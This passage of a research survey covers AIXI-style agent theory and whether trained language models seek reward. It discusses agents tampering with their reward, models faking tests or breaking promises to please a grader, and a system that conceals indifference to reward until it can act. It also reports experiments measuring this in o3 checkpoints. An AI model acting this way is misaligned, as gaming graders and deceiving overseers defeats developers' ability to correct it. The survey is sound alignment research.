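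They call the condition the most objectionable feature of their theory and consider several responses:

- Humans may simply not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an extension to cover them.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- People who seem to prefer death to some kinds of life may, in effect, give some probability to an afterlife.
- People should accept the condition, strange as it is.

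Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI with a user's goals would go wrong when it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only after something else had gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no reason to. The critical post strongly rejects this argument. Its author would normally expect hidden tortures to be no more common than hidden ice creams, and sees the agent's unequal treatment of them as a weakness of infra-Bayesianism itself.

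A commenter replied that an infra-Bayesian agent soon learns that some things aren't maximally horrible, so it has no reason to smash an intact chair, for instance. That is true of things the agent can observe, but the problem comes from copies it can't. A more relevant reply, apparently Kosoy's, is that worst-case reasoning leads to monotonicity only if the agent must allow that anything might be running somewhere. The theory makes this allowance because it helps hypotheses behave well when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world, which may be important for learning.

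Ogren's post presents a new bridge transform that removes the condition, with mathematics by Kosoy. The old transform allowed that any program might be running, but the new one keeps only the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. A hypothesis can now imply that a program isn't running, so an agent can have a reason to prevent suffering.

But under the new transform, learning more can introduce possibilities that the agent had excluded. An agent that knows nothing about a program's output concludes that the program has no connection with physics. If the agent then learns the output, the transform treats the program as running. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel mentioned a similar fix and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody has yet proved that physicalist agents learn well under either transform, so it is unclear how much this fix interferes with learning.

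### Reading the goal from the user's program

If people are computations that the world runs, an AI might infer a user's goal from the user's own program. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) calls a proposal of this kind Physicalist Superimitation, formerly PreDCA. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists it as one candidate approach of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which works on the theory of agents. "Computational superimitation" appears to be a newer name for it.

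Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence suggests how such an inference could work. For a program *G* and a possible goal *U*, it is

$$g=-\log_2 P(\text{a random policy does at least as well as } G \text{ by the standard of } U).$$

Suppose only one random policy in 1,024 would keep the plants as healthy as the gardener does, but one in eight would produce equally high sensor readings. The gardener then scores 10 bits as someone who wants healthy plants and 3 bits as someone who wants high readings, so wanting healthy plants better explains the gardener's behavior.

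The goal "do exactly what the gardener does" would score higher still. Kosoy reports that Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a goal, but disagrees with them. Penalising complicated goals should help, because the gardener-copying goal has to spell out everything the gardener would do.

The measure depends on how the gardener's program would respond to every possible input, which could make the inferred goal harder to manipulate. If the AI talks the gardener into asking for moss, it has supplied one input but hasn't changed how the program would respond to the others. This helps only if the AI has identified the right program and models it accurately.

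Wyeth objects to assistance games because designers can't specify whose preferences the agent should learn, and the same objection applies here. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Wyeth adds that very few people understand the assumptions of computational superimitation well enough to question them. Wyeth also hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have solved the problem and build a superintelligence.

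CORAL replied that it hopes to build one this way, but only once the theory is much more developed. It wants to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, connect them to fields such as cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on small models. It would support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL, but without one it won't commit to waiting for academic consensus. This reply partly answers the worry about haste, but it doesn't explain how to specify the user.

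### Where the goal is stored, and what protects it

In Orseau and Ring's design, the goal is in the calculation that the programmers use to choose the initial bits. The agent can't change that calculation once they have chosen the bits, but the calculation doesn't control the agent afterwards either. Whether the agent pursues the goal therefore depends on how well the programmers predicted what the world would do to those bits.

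A physicalist agent's goal is written in its source code and refers to computations anywhere in the world. Tampering with a sensor doesn't satisfy the goal, though a good simulation might. Under superimitation, the source code contains only a rule for finding the gardener's goal, so the designers have less to write down. But an error in identifying the gardener would give the agent someone else's goal.

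Neither version of physicalism protects the hardware that holds the code. A physicalist agent can represent a drip above its computer as an ordinary part of the world and has a reason to move the pot. But Ogren notes that formal guarantees for these agents assume, among other things, an uncorrupted memory, so they would no longer apply once water corrupted it.

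## What has to change when computation is limited?

Nobody can build most of the agents described so far, because they need unlimited computation. A real agent has to stop calculating at some point and act.

### How far AIXI is from a program

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, used a hierarchy of levels to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. An ordinary program can solve the problems on level 1. Each higher level adds a device that can tell whether the programs one level down ever finish. Level 2 contains exactly the limit-computable problems, meaning those for which an ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. No ordinary program can do this for problems above level 2.

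| Agent with discounted rewards | Level that suffices for the best action | Level that suffices for coming within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI, corrected definition | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never stops | 2 | 1 |

The corrected definition also counts the rewards of programs that later stop producing output. This lowers the agent's level of incomputability by one, because the agent no longer has to check that a history never ends.

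Accepting any action within ε of the best reduces the agent's incomputability by another level, because the agent no longer has to recognise ties, which reflective AIXI needed its oracle to do. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01, for example, only needs estimates accurate to within 0.005. The margin can also shrink over time, so that the loss tends to zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also presents a limit-computable agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal on average. Agents with a suitable reflective oracle are limit-computable too.

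Limit-computable agents still aren't programs that can act on time. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI isn't computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts like AIXI and 1 forever after it deviates. AIXI would give this environment some weight, say 0.001. After enough zeros, the expected reward from carrying on would fall below 0.001, while the expected reward from deviating would be at least 0.001. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. Settling for nearly best actions doesn't always make the agent computable either, because for some universal machines, even an action within 1/9 of the best would reveal whether a certain program ever finishes.

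### AIXI*tl*

Another way to get a computable agent is to compete only with programs of limited size and speed. Hutter does this with AIXI*tl*, which considers programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will earn from then on. AIXI*tl* works as follows:

1. Before its first action, it writes out every string of *l*<sub>P</sub> bits and checks which ones are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself. A program overrates itself if its claim is higher than its expected reward under the universal prior.
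2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most *l* bits long.
3. In each cycle, it runs all of them on the history for *t* steps. If a program hasn't finished by then, its claim counts as 0.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim, receives a percept and returns to step 3.

Suppose one greenhouse program would pull the left lever and reports a value of 0.2, a second would open a valve and reports 0.5, and a third would pull the right lever and reports 0.9. If only the first two have proofs that they never overestimate their value, AIXI*tl* opens the valve. Without the proof requirement, a program could be selected by reporting the maximum value.

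Hutter proves that AIXI*tl*'s claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. But AIXI*tl* ignores a program that acts well if the program can't support its actions with a high claim. It may also switch to a program that then has to continue a plan it would never have started, like a chess player taking over someone else's game.

Each cycle takes on the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. If *t* is a million and the computer performs a billion steps per second, then, ignoring constant factors, AIXI*tl* needs about 17 minutes per action for *l* = 20, 35 years for *l* = 40 and 37 million years for *l* = 60. Twenty bits is the length of two and a half typed characters. Checking the proofs takes another *l*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup> · 2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup> steps before the first action, which is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> years for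 proofs of 100 bits.

### Priors that penalise running time

AIXI*tl* treats a program that takes *t* steps as well as one that takes ten, and excludes one that takes *t* + 1. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, penalises slowness gradually. In a later version by Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter, a program of ℓ bits that needs *t* steps to produce the data has a weight of

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}.$$

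Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A hostile hypothesis that has to simulate a universe for 2<sup>60</sup> steps therefore loses as much weight as if it were 60 bits longer. Filan and colleagues proved in 2016 that their prior learns to predict data from any source that a program can estimate in polynomial time. The prior is computable, but computing it can take doubly exponential time, which makes it impractical.

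According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), prediction would be efficient if we could efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. There may be no efficient way to do this. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that computing this length is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist, and much of modern cryptography relies on them.

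A speed prior can also change what an agent believes about things it can't see, and so change what it does if it cares about those things. In the greenhouse with a wall, the agent gave odds of 1,024 to 1 to program W, in which the valve waters the hidden plants, over program S, in which it drips only on the sensor. But S doesn't have to compute what the water does to the plants. If this makes S run 1,000 times faster than W, the odds under the speed prior are only 1,024 to 1,000. Opening the valve then has an expected utility of about 0.51, while pouring water over the wall by hand has 0.9, so the agent pours by hand.

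### Approximations that run

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) presents MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that ordinary computers could run. It replaces both computationally demanding parts of AIXI's action rule.

It uses prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. The most recent bits of the history determine which branches to follow through a tree to a leaf, which holds an estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1. If seven ones and one zero have been recorded at a leaf, the estimate is (7 + ½)/(8 + 1), or about 83%. The context tree weighting (CTW) algorithm averages over all trees up to a given depth without listing each one, and gives smaller trees more weight.

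The agent samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. It uses its model to simulate a few hundred, tries actions that have done well so far more often, and takes the action with the highest average reward. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and Go programs also used it.

On eight small problems, including a maze and a three-card version of poker, the agent came close to the best possible performance, though it sometimes needed a lot of experience, such as five million cycles for the poker game. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in a 17 × 17 maze with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent could sense only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and whether food was close by. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

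That is impressive for an agent that started with no information about the game and could take so little into account. Its trees covered only the last 96 bits, which is fewer than four cycles at 26 bits each, and it planned only four cycles ahead. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

The agent also had to explore at random, because planning far enough ahead to account for the value of information took too much computation. In the online Pac-Man test, almost every action was random at first, and about 37% still were after 100,000 cycles. Mistakes there weren't permanent, because a caught Pac-Man starts again. The performance theorem for this kind of agent likewise assumes an environment without traps, so it doesn't cover a greenhouse where one random action could kill the plants.

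Later versions use richer models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets the trees branch on the answers to yes-or-no questions about the history, such as "has the soil been dry for three cycles?", instead of only on the latest bits. With ten questions, the agent can average over 2<sup>1024</sup> trees, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of questions.

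Those questions are fixed from the start. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, let a human operator add new models while the agent runs. A new model *i* enters with the weight

$$w_i=\nu_i\,e^{-\eta L},$$

where ν<sub>i</sub> is its prior weight, *L* is the whole mixture's total prediction loss so far and η is a learning rate. The newcomer starts as if it had predicted exactly as well as the mixture up to then. In simulated epidemics, the agent quickly made use of better models.

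This lets a gardener add a soil variable to the agent's model after the start. But the agent weights models only by how well they predict its reward. If a model that tracks the soil and one that tracks only the sensor predict the same rewards, experience won't raise the soil model's weight relative to the other's.

### An agent without a model of the world

Most practical reinforcement learning doesn't use a model of the environment at all. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give the first proof that an agent of this kind can be close to optimal in general environments. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its return, which is the total discounted reward from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

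$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

AIQI's hypotheses are rules that predict the return from the history and the next action. AIQI mixes them by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead. Like Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions, it improves on its current behaviour one action at a time.

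Returns arrive late, so AIQI cuts them off after *H* steps, rounds them, and records one only every *N* steps. Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0 there are settings for which

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\le\varepsilon$$

with probability one, in every environment ν of the class. *V*\* is the best value still achievable after the history, and *V*<sup>π</sup> is the value of what AIQI does. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to act at random once in 2,000 steps, round returns to 2,000 levels, cut them off after 149 steps and record one every 226 steps.

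AIXI can't have this guarantee for ε below 1/4, because no agent that never randomises can. But the theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own returns. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet this condition, so the agent in the theorem is still incomputable. It also never stops taking some random actions. If one of two actions always floods the greenhouse, these random actions alone have an even chance of causing a flood within about 2,800 steps.

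Kim and Lee use the same proof to show that Self-AIXI comes within ε of optimal if it sometimes acts at random. The swimmer on the beach, for example, eventually jumps in and finds out that it can swim. This result doesn't need the questionable condition in the original Self-AIXI proof.

AIQI is weaker at learning from somebody else's behaviour. If a gardener chooses the actions during training, AIQI learns what each action earns when the gardener also chooses the later ones, but AIQI may not follow the same plan afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that it can fail in this way where another agent would succeed, which matters for any design that relies on a mentor.

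Designers could give Hibbard's agent a goal about plants because it could compute utility from the soil variable in its model. AIQI has no model, so designers can give it a goal only through the numbers it receives.

### Planning with an approximate predictor

Suppose designers keep the world model and train it to imitate AIXI's mixture. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks what happens when an agent plans with such a model. During training, some policy β chooses the actions, and the model's average excess prediction error over an episode is at most η bits. The agent then follows a different policy π. If values lie between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of π's value is wrong by at most

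$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta},$$

where κ is the largest factor by which π makes any situation more likely than β did. With η = 0.001, the limit is about 0.02 if κ is 1 and about 0.59 if κ is 1,000.

If a situation never came up in training, κ is infinite and this bound no longer helps. In one of Suwandi's examples, the safe action earns 0.5 and an untried action earns 0.9 on average, but the model predicts only 0.1 for the untried action. The model has no training error, yet the agent gives up 0.4 by staying with the safe action. Overestimates are more dangerous, because a planner searches for high predicted values and will find the situations where its model's predictions are too high.

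A small average error can also allow a large error in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that if the average error is η, the total prediction error in an environment whose shortest program has *K* bits can be of order η · 2<sup>*K*</sup>. With *K* = 30, an average error of a billionth of a bit is enough for an error of order 1. Suwandi shows that acting can multiply this error by a factor of κ, and that this happens in infinitely many computable environments. Using only computable predictors doesn't remove the problem.

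The same gap affects cautious agents. The Golden Handcuffs agent calls a mentor when the best value it can expect is too low. Suwandi derives a stricter threshold that ensures an approximate agent makes every call the ideal agent would make. But a counterexample shows that the two agents can make exactly the same calls and still differ in which events they avoid.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

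Even a perfect model is of limited use to an agent that can't finish running it. Suppose a controller will open the greenhouse valve tomorrow if a very long calculation gives an even number. AIXI is defined as running every program to the end, so it knows the result. A bounded agent may not be able to finish the calculation in time, so it needs a probability for the result. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply one, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, including those nobody has worked out yet.

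Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer in 2016 called logical induction. Their algorithm gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as in a betting market, and adjusts the prices as it proves more statements. No efficient trading strategy must be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the price of "this digit of π is a 7" was always 0.3, and about one digit in ten was a 7, a trader could keep profiting by selling. The algorithm therefore has to move the price towards 0.1, even for digits it hasn't calculated.

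The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that uncertainty about mathematics can follow a coherent rule. This matters for goals because scoring a state of the world is also a calculation. If the utility function is the number of plants alive in ten years, an agent with an accurate simulator but only an hour to run it has to estimate the value of its own utility function. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's ideal policy ignores how much computation the agent uses. An agent with limited computation has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and skipping one that affects the goal can do as much harm as a false belief.

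### A model smaller than the world

An embedded agent remains limited however much memory it adds. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite region of a world that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life. However large the agent is, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

They also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could on one particular objective, interactivity, which rewards complex behaviour that can be predicted from the agent's past. Other goals may not require endless learning. A thermostat, for example, works without learning at all. But an agent that pursues a goal in a changing world will often have to replace parts of its model.

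An agent with limited memory has to choose which parts of the world to model. Suppose the greenhouse agent has room for only one variable, either the soil's moisture or the sensor's reading. If it keeps the variable that better predicts its percepts, it keeps the sensor's reading. A utility function that counts wet soil then has to use that reading instead, so it no longer protects against the wet sponge, even though nobody has changed the goal.

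Every revision of the model also requires a new translation of the goal. De Blanc's method moved the target from the third position in a corridor to the fourth in a single step. If each revision has a 1% chance of an error like that, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 revisions. The designers would need a way to check each translation, or a description of the goal that doesn't depend on the model's details.

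### Successors that the agent can't simulate

A bounded agent may want to improve its own program or build a better one. AIXI never needs to, since no program could calculate better. AIXI*tl* doesn't rewrite itself either, because its main loop is fixed by design.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code. It contains a program that searches for proofs, and it switches to new code only when it has proved that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Its utility function is among the axioms of these proofs, so each rewrite is an improvement according to the utility function it had before the rewrite.

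This requires a proof about everything the successor will do, but a successor is most useful when it can find actions that the original can't. Suppose the greenhouse agent builds a successor that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe for the plants. The agent doesn't know which actions these will be, so it would like to reason that any action the successor proves safe is safe. But if both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent would have to check every action in advance, which is the work it built the successor to do.

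Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor's own successor must use a still weaker one. An agent that starts with ten such systems, each weaker than the last, runs out after ten generations.

People trust competent colleagues without proofs, so the obstacle may come from demanding certainty. Logical induction gives this view some support. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it learned that it would later assign a statement a high probability, it would assign it a high probability now. But a successor can have accurate beliefs and a different goal, and no comparable theorem covers that case.

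### Does wireheading survive approximation?

Requiring an agent only to come within ε of the best plan's value doesn't by itself prevent wireheading. Suppose that, by the agent's own beliefs, honest work is worth 0.6 and the best plan for taking over the reward is worth 0.95. Any agent within 0.1 of the best must then make some attempt to tamper. If honest work were worth 0.9, the agent could work honestly, but the definition wouldn't require it to. The designers would have to define honest work and add a rule that prefers it among the nearly best plans.

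Kim and Lee's theorem has a stronger consequence, which they don't draw. Suppose that in the true environment, tampering earns a reward of 1 per step forever and remains possible, while nothing else earns more than 0.6. AIQI must come within ε of the best achievable value, so with ε = 0.1 it must eventually tamper. It needs no hypothesis about cameras or displays to do so, because it keeps taking random actions and observing the rewards that follow. AIXI might never try tampering if its prior made tampering look bad enough, whereas AIQI can avoid it in the long run only if it loses the opportunity.

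Whether AIXI*tl* would tamper with its reward depends on its limits on program length, *l*, and computation time, *t*. It would tamper if some program within those limits could justify claiming more reward from tampering than any such program could justify claiming from honest work. Nobody knows how large the limits would have to be.

No theorem of this kind covers the approximations that people have run. The agents in AIXIjs planned by sampling a limited number of futures and still went to the blue tile, but their models already included the tile's effect. An agent like the Pac-Man player has no way to represent where its reward comes from, and could only learn that tampering increases its reward after doing it by accident.

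This will probably change as models get richer, because Cohen's argument assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as a person does. How soon is hard to predict from the agent's training. If all the training data come from honest work, tampering is a rarely visited situation of the kind Suwandi's bounds don't cover. The model may underrate tampering and leave the reward alone, or overrate it and try it when it doesn't work.

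## How far do these results apply to trained AI systems?

The most capable AI systems today are large language models. Their developers first train a neural network to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic grader can score. Nobody programs AIXI's action rule into these systems, so the theorems are relevant to them only if training produces a system that acts much as AIXI would.

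### The convergence claim

Wyeth and Ebtekar, who run a new AI safety organisation called AIXI Labs, believe that agents which learn continually over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI as they become increasingly powerful". They say this claim "needs to be made more rigorous", and they are unsure how closely such agents would approach AIXI or by what path. Their open questions include how to model an embedded agent that reasons about itself as it improves, and how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses. They also don't know how an ideal predictor should handle missing probability, or whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's.

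Wyeth provisionally defends a weaker position, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. If nothing stronger is true, a theorem about AIXI can reveal a problem that designers should look for, but it can't predict what a trained system will do.

A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the stronger claim could mean either that somebody could define a series of long-horizon agents that approach AIXI, or that the systems companies actually build will approach AIXI as they improve. The commenter finds the first plausible but sees little reason to believe the second.

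### What the theory of prediction supports

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) asks why a learner should ever predict new data well. Suppose an unknown function turns each of 19 numbers into one of the same 19 numbers, and a learner has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them turn 0 into each of the 19 numbers, so guessing that 0 stays 0 requires a bias that the data don't supply. Past experience can't supply it either, because "what worked before will work again" is itself a prediction.

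They propose a bias towards short programs that can consult everything the learner already has access to, such as stored files and the web. Call this background information *q*, and let *M*<sup>q</sup> be Solomonoff's mixture over programs that can read it. For any data *x* and any rival predictor with code *p*, they prove that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le I^q(p:x)+c .$$

Here *L* is the total prediction error, μ<sub>p</sub> is the rival predictor, *I*<sup>q</sup>(*p*:*x*) is the information about *x* that *p* contains and *q* lacks, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the rival or the data. A rival with next year's weather records built in could predict the greenhouse's humidity far better than *M*<sup>q</sup>, but nobody could write that rival today.

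The theorem is about a predictor with unlimited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that neural networks roughly approximate this predictor. For example, there are disproportionately many ways to set a wide network's parameters so that it computes something a much narrower network could also compute. A random search among settings that fit the data therefore tends to find a simple solution. They leave open whether this extends to a preference for short programs in general, and what it means for the training methods people use.

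Even if it does extend that far, it covers only the prediction half of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression, and note that following AIXI would mean adding explicit planning to the resulting predictor. They leave open how far models learn to plan implicitly during fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and call their own arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fair to compare it with a network and its training method over a whole lifetime, or to compare a trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

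A system that performs well in training may also behave differently from AIXI. No agent has a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable environments, so a method that keeps raising this average brings a system's performance closer to AIXI's. To get close to the maximum everywhere, the system would have to tamper wherever doing so increases its reward, as Kim and Lee's agent must. But developers choose the training environments, and they have good reason to repair any in which they catch a model tampering. Even nearly perfect scores in the remaining environments would not show whether a system would cover the camera in a greenhouse where it could do so.

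### Does a trained system pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained system. The argument starts from how training uses reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network takes action *a* after history *h*, receives a reward *R*, and the training program then changes the network's parameters θ:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h).$$

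Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*) is the probability the network gave to the action, and α sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes the action more probable in similar situations. The reward only scales the change, and the rule doesn't require the network to receive the reward as an input or to predict it.

Suppose a developer trains a greenhouse network until it reliably pulls the left lever, and the gardener then puts up a sign saying that only the right lever will give a reward from tomorrow. An AIXI that has learned to trust signs switches at once. The network might keep pulling left until it happens to try the right lever and the reward changes its parameters. It also has no tendency to cover the camera if it has never been rewarded for doing so. If it understood its own training, it might deliberately avoid tampering. A network that cares about plants could foresee that rewards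 for covering the camera would make it care about covering cameras instead, and a realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, has reason to prevent such a change.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model earns high reward by unintended means, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. Either can occur without the other.

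| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts as intended** | Solves a coding task without considering its score | Could fake the tests, but expects a grader to notice and solves the task |
| **Earns reward by unintended means** | A boat in a racing game spins in circles | Fakes the tests because it expects a higher score |

AIXI always belongs in the right-hand column. In Turner's view, training may well leave a system in the left-hand column, so reward hacking alone isn't evidence that a system resembles AIXI.

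In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth concedes that reinforcement learning produces a policy whose planning, if any, is hidden, so AIXI theory may overestimate how much of a model's workings people can use. But Wyeth expects future models to have information about their rewards that current models lack. Companies want models that work on a task for weeks and learn as they go. Such a model would be updated many times during one task, and a competent one could probably tell from the updates how well it was doing. Developers might also write the rewards into the model's input, much as AIXI receives them, because that would make the model easier to steer. Wyeth asks whether models would act on these rewards.

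Turner's objection is mostly about whether a trained model pursues reward. Including the reward in a model's input lets the model pursue that reward, but the model can still act for other reasons.

### Goals that nobody intended

Another critic, commenting on Wyeth's post, calls AIXI "blind to inner alignment", which is the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. AIXI's objective is part of its definition, so its theory seems to leave out goals that arise by accident. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training environments. To learn how training history shapes these goals, they compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks and observed the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

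Wyeth replies that AIXI can fail in a similar way. If a hostile hypothesis misled AIXI about the source of its rewards, AIXI would look like a system with the wrong goal. Wyeth adds that the comparison relies on a distinction between goals and beliefs that may not be valid, and admits to being confused about it. AIXI's failure can end, because AIXI discards a hypothesis as soon as it receives a reward that the hypothesis ruled out. But a trained system that pursues something other than reward could predict every reward correctly and have no false belief to give up.

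Wyeth describes three ways in which a system on its way to superintelligence might stop pursuing reward:

- After deployment, rewards no longer change the system as they did in training, and whatever it learned to pursue no longer makes sense.
- The system reflects on itself, perhaps realises that rewards are just another part of physics, and stops caring about them. It keeps earning them so that nobody changes it, until it has a chance to act.
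- The system always pursued a proxy that happened to match reward, until something changed, such as the year or the president.

Wyeth now worries less about the second and especially the third. Training rewards a competent system for success across a very wide range of tasks and several changes of training method, so any proxy must already have survived many shifts. Wyeth also asks why a new date that could change the system's goal wouldn't damage its abilities too.

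One answer is that experience corrects a system's mistakes about facts but not its goals. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, so if the coin was moved, it could still run skilfully without pursuing the goal its developers intended. That agent had seen little variety in training, whereas Wyeth's argument is about systems that have seen a great deal. More variety should eliminate proxy goals that fail on some training task, but not one that fails only in situations that training never included, such as being able to overpower the people who give the rewards. Wyeth isn't convinced that this is a real problem, but doesn't think anyone should proceed as if it weren't.

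### Reward as a signal that people adjust

The commenter who separated the two convergence claims also argues that AIXI solves the wrong problem. Developers use rewards to elicit behaviour they want, and if a reward elicits something else, they change the reward, the task or the training method. AIXI's definition includes no developer who makes these changes. On this view, Cohen's result that an advanced agent would interfere with its reward is unsurprising, because it concerns learners for which reward never had to work as a signal. The commenter thinks a better theory would start from assistance games, in which the agent learns what people want from how they act.

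The objection also explains why developers mostly use pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes make it easier to judge what deserves a reward, and pretraining on data that people share with the AI may make it easier to predict how the AI will generalise. The commenter concludes that developers will move to longer horizons only if they can still get the behaviour they want, and asks for a model of how things could go wrong along the way. This model would describe a series of agents, each better than the last at learning what people want, ending in one that ignores the signal as AIXI does.

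Nobody has supplied such a series, so the claim that practical systems converge to AIXI is still a conjecture. But the objection assumes that developers will notice when the signal fails. If a model earns its reward by working out what the grader wants, and the grader wants the right thing, developers will see no failure. Commercial pressure also pushes them towards long tasks, which are the hardest to judge. AIXI Labs does not want to speed this up, and wrote in a reply to comments that it will, if anything, advocate against training language models to be more like AIXI.

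### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

To find out whether a model follows its grader or its developers, researchers have to make the two disagree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believe. They further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

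They used documents because a model may disbelieve an implausible claim in its instructions, or recognise a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want.

The models came from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, over about 300 trials per condition.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership values honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership values completion | Difference |
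|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken more promises in the second condition, so its difference would have been negative. The difference is more informative than either rate alone because, in the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

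Højmark and colleagues also taught models that the grader and some other authority, such as users, preferred different coding styles, for instance single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later models favoured the grader's style more on average. When the documents instead described two other authorities with conflicting preferences, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. This counts against the explanation that later models simply absorb documents better. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

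This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. It also weakens the strong reading of Turner's claim, since these models' behaviour depended on their beliefs about reward and not only on the rewards they had received. But the o3 models had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released product. The size of the trend also varied from test to test, and models sometimes recognised such set-ups as tests and chose the side they thought would look better.

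The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji reports failing to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the amount or kind of reinforcement learning may matter. It doesn't refute the original result, because it was one person's project on a training course and Olmo 3 differs in many ways from the model in the original study.

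### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start.

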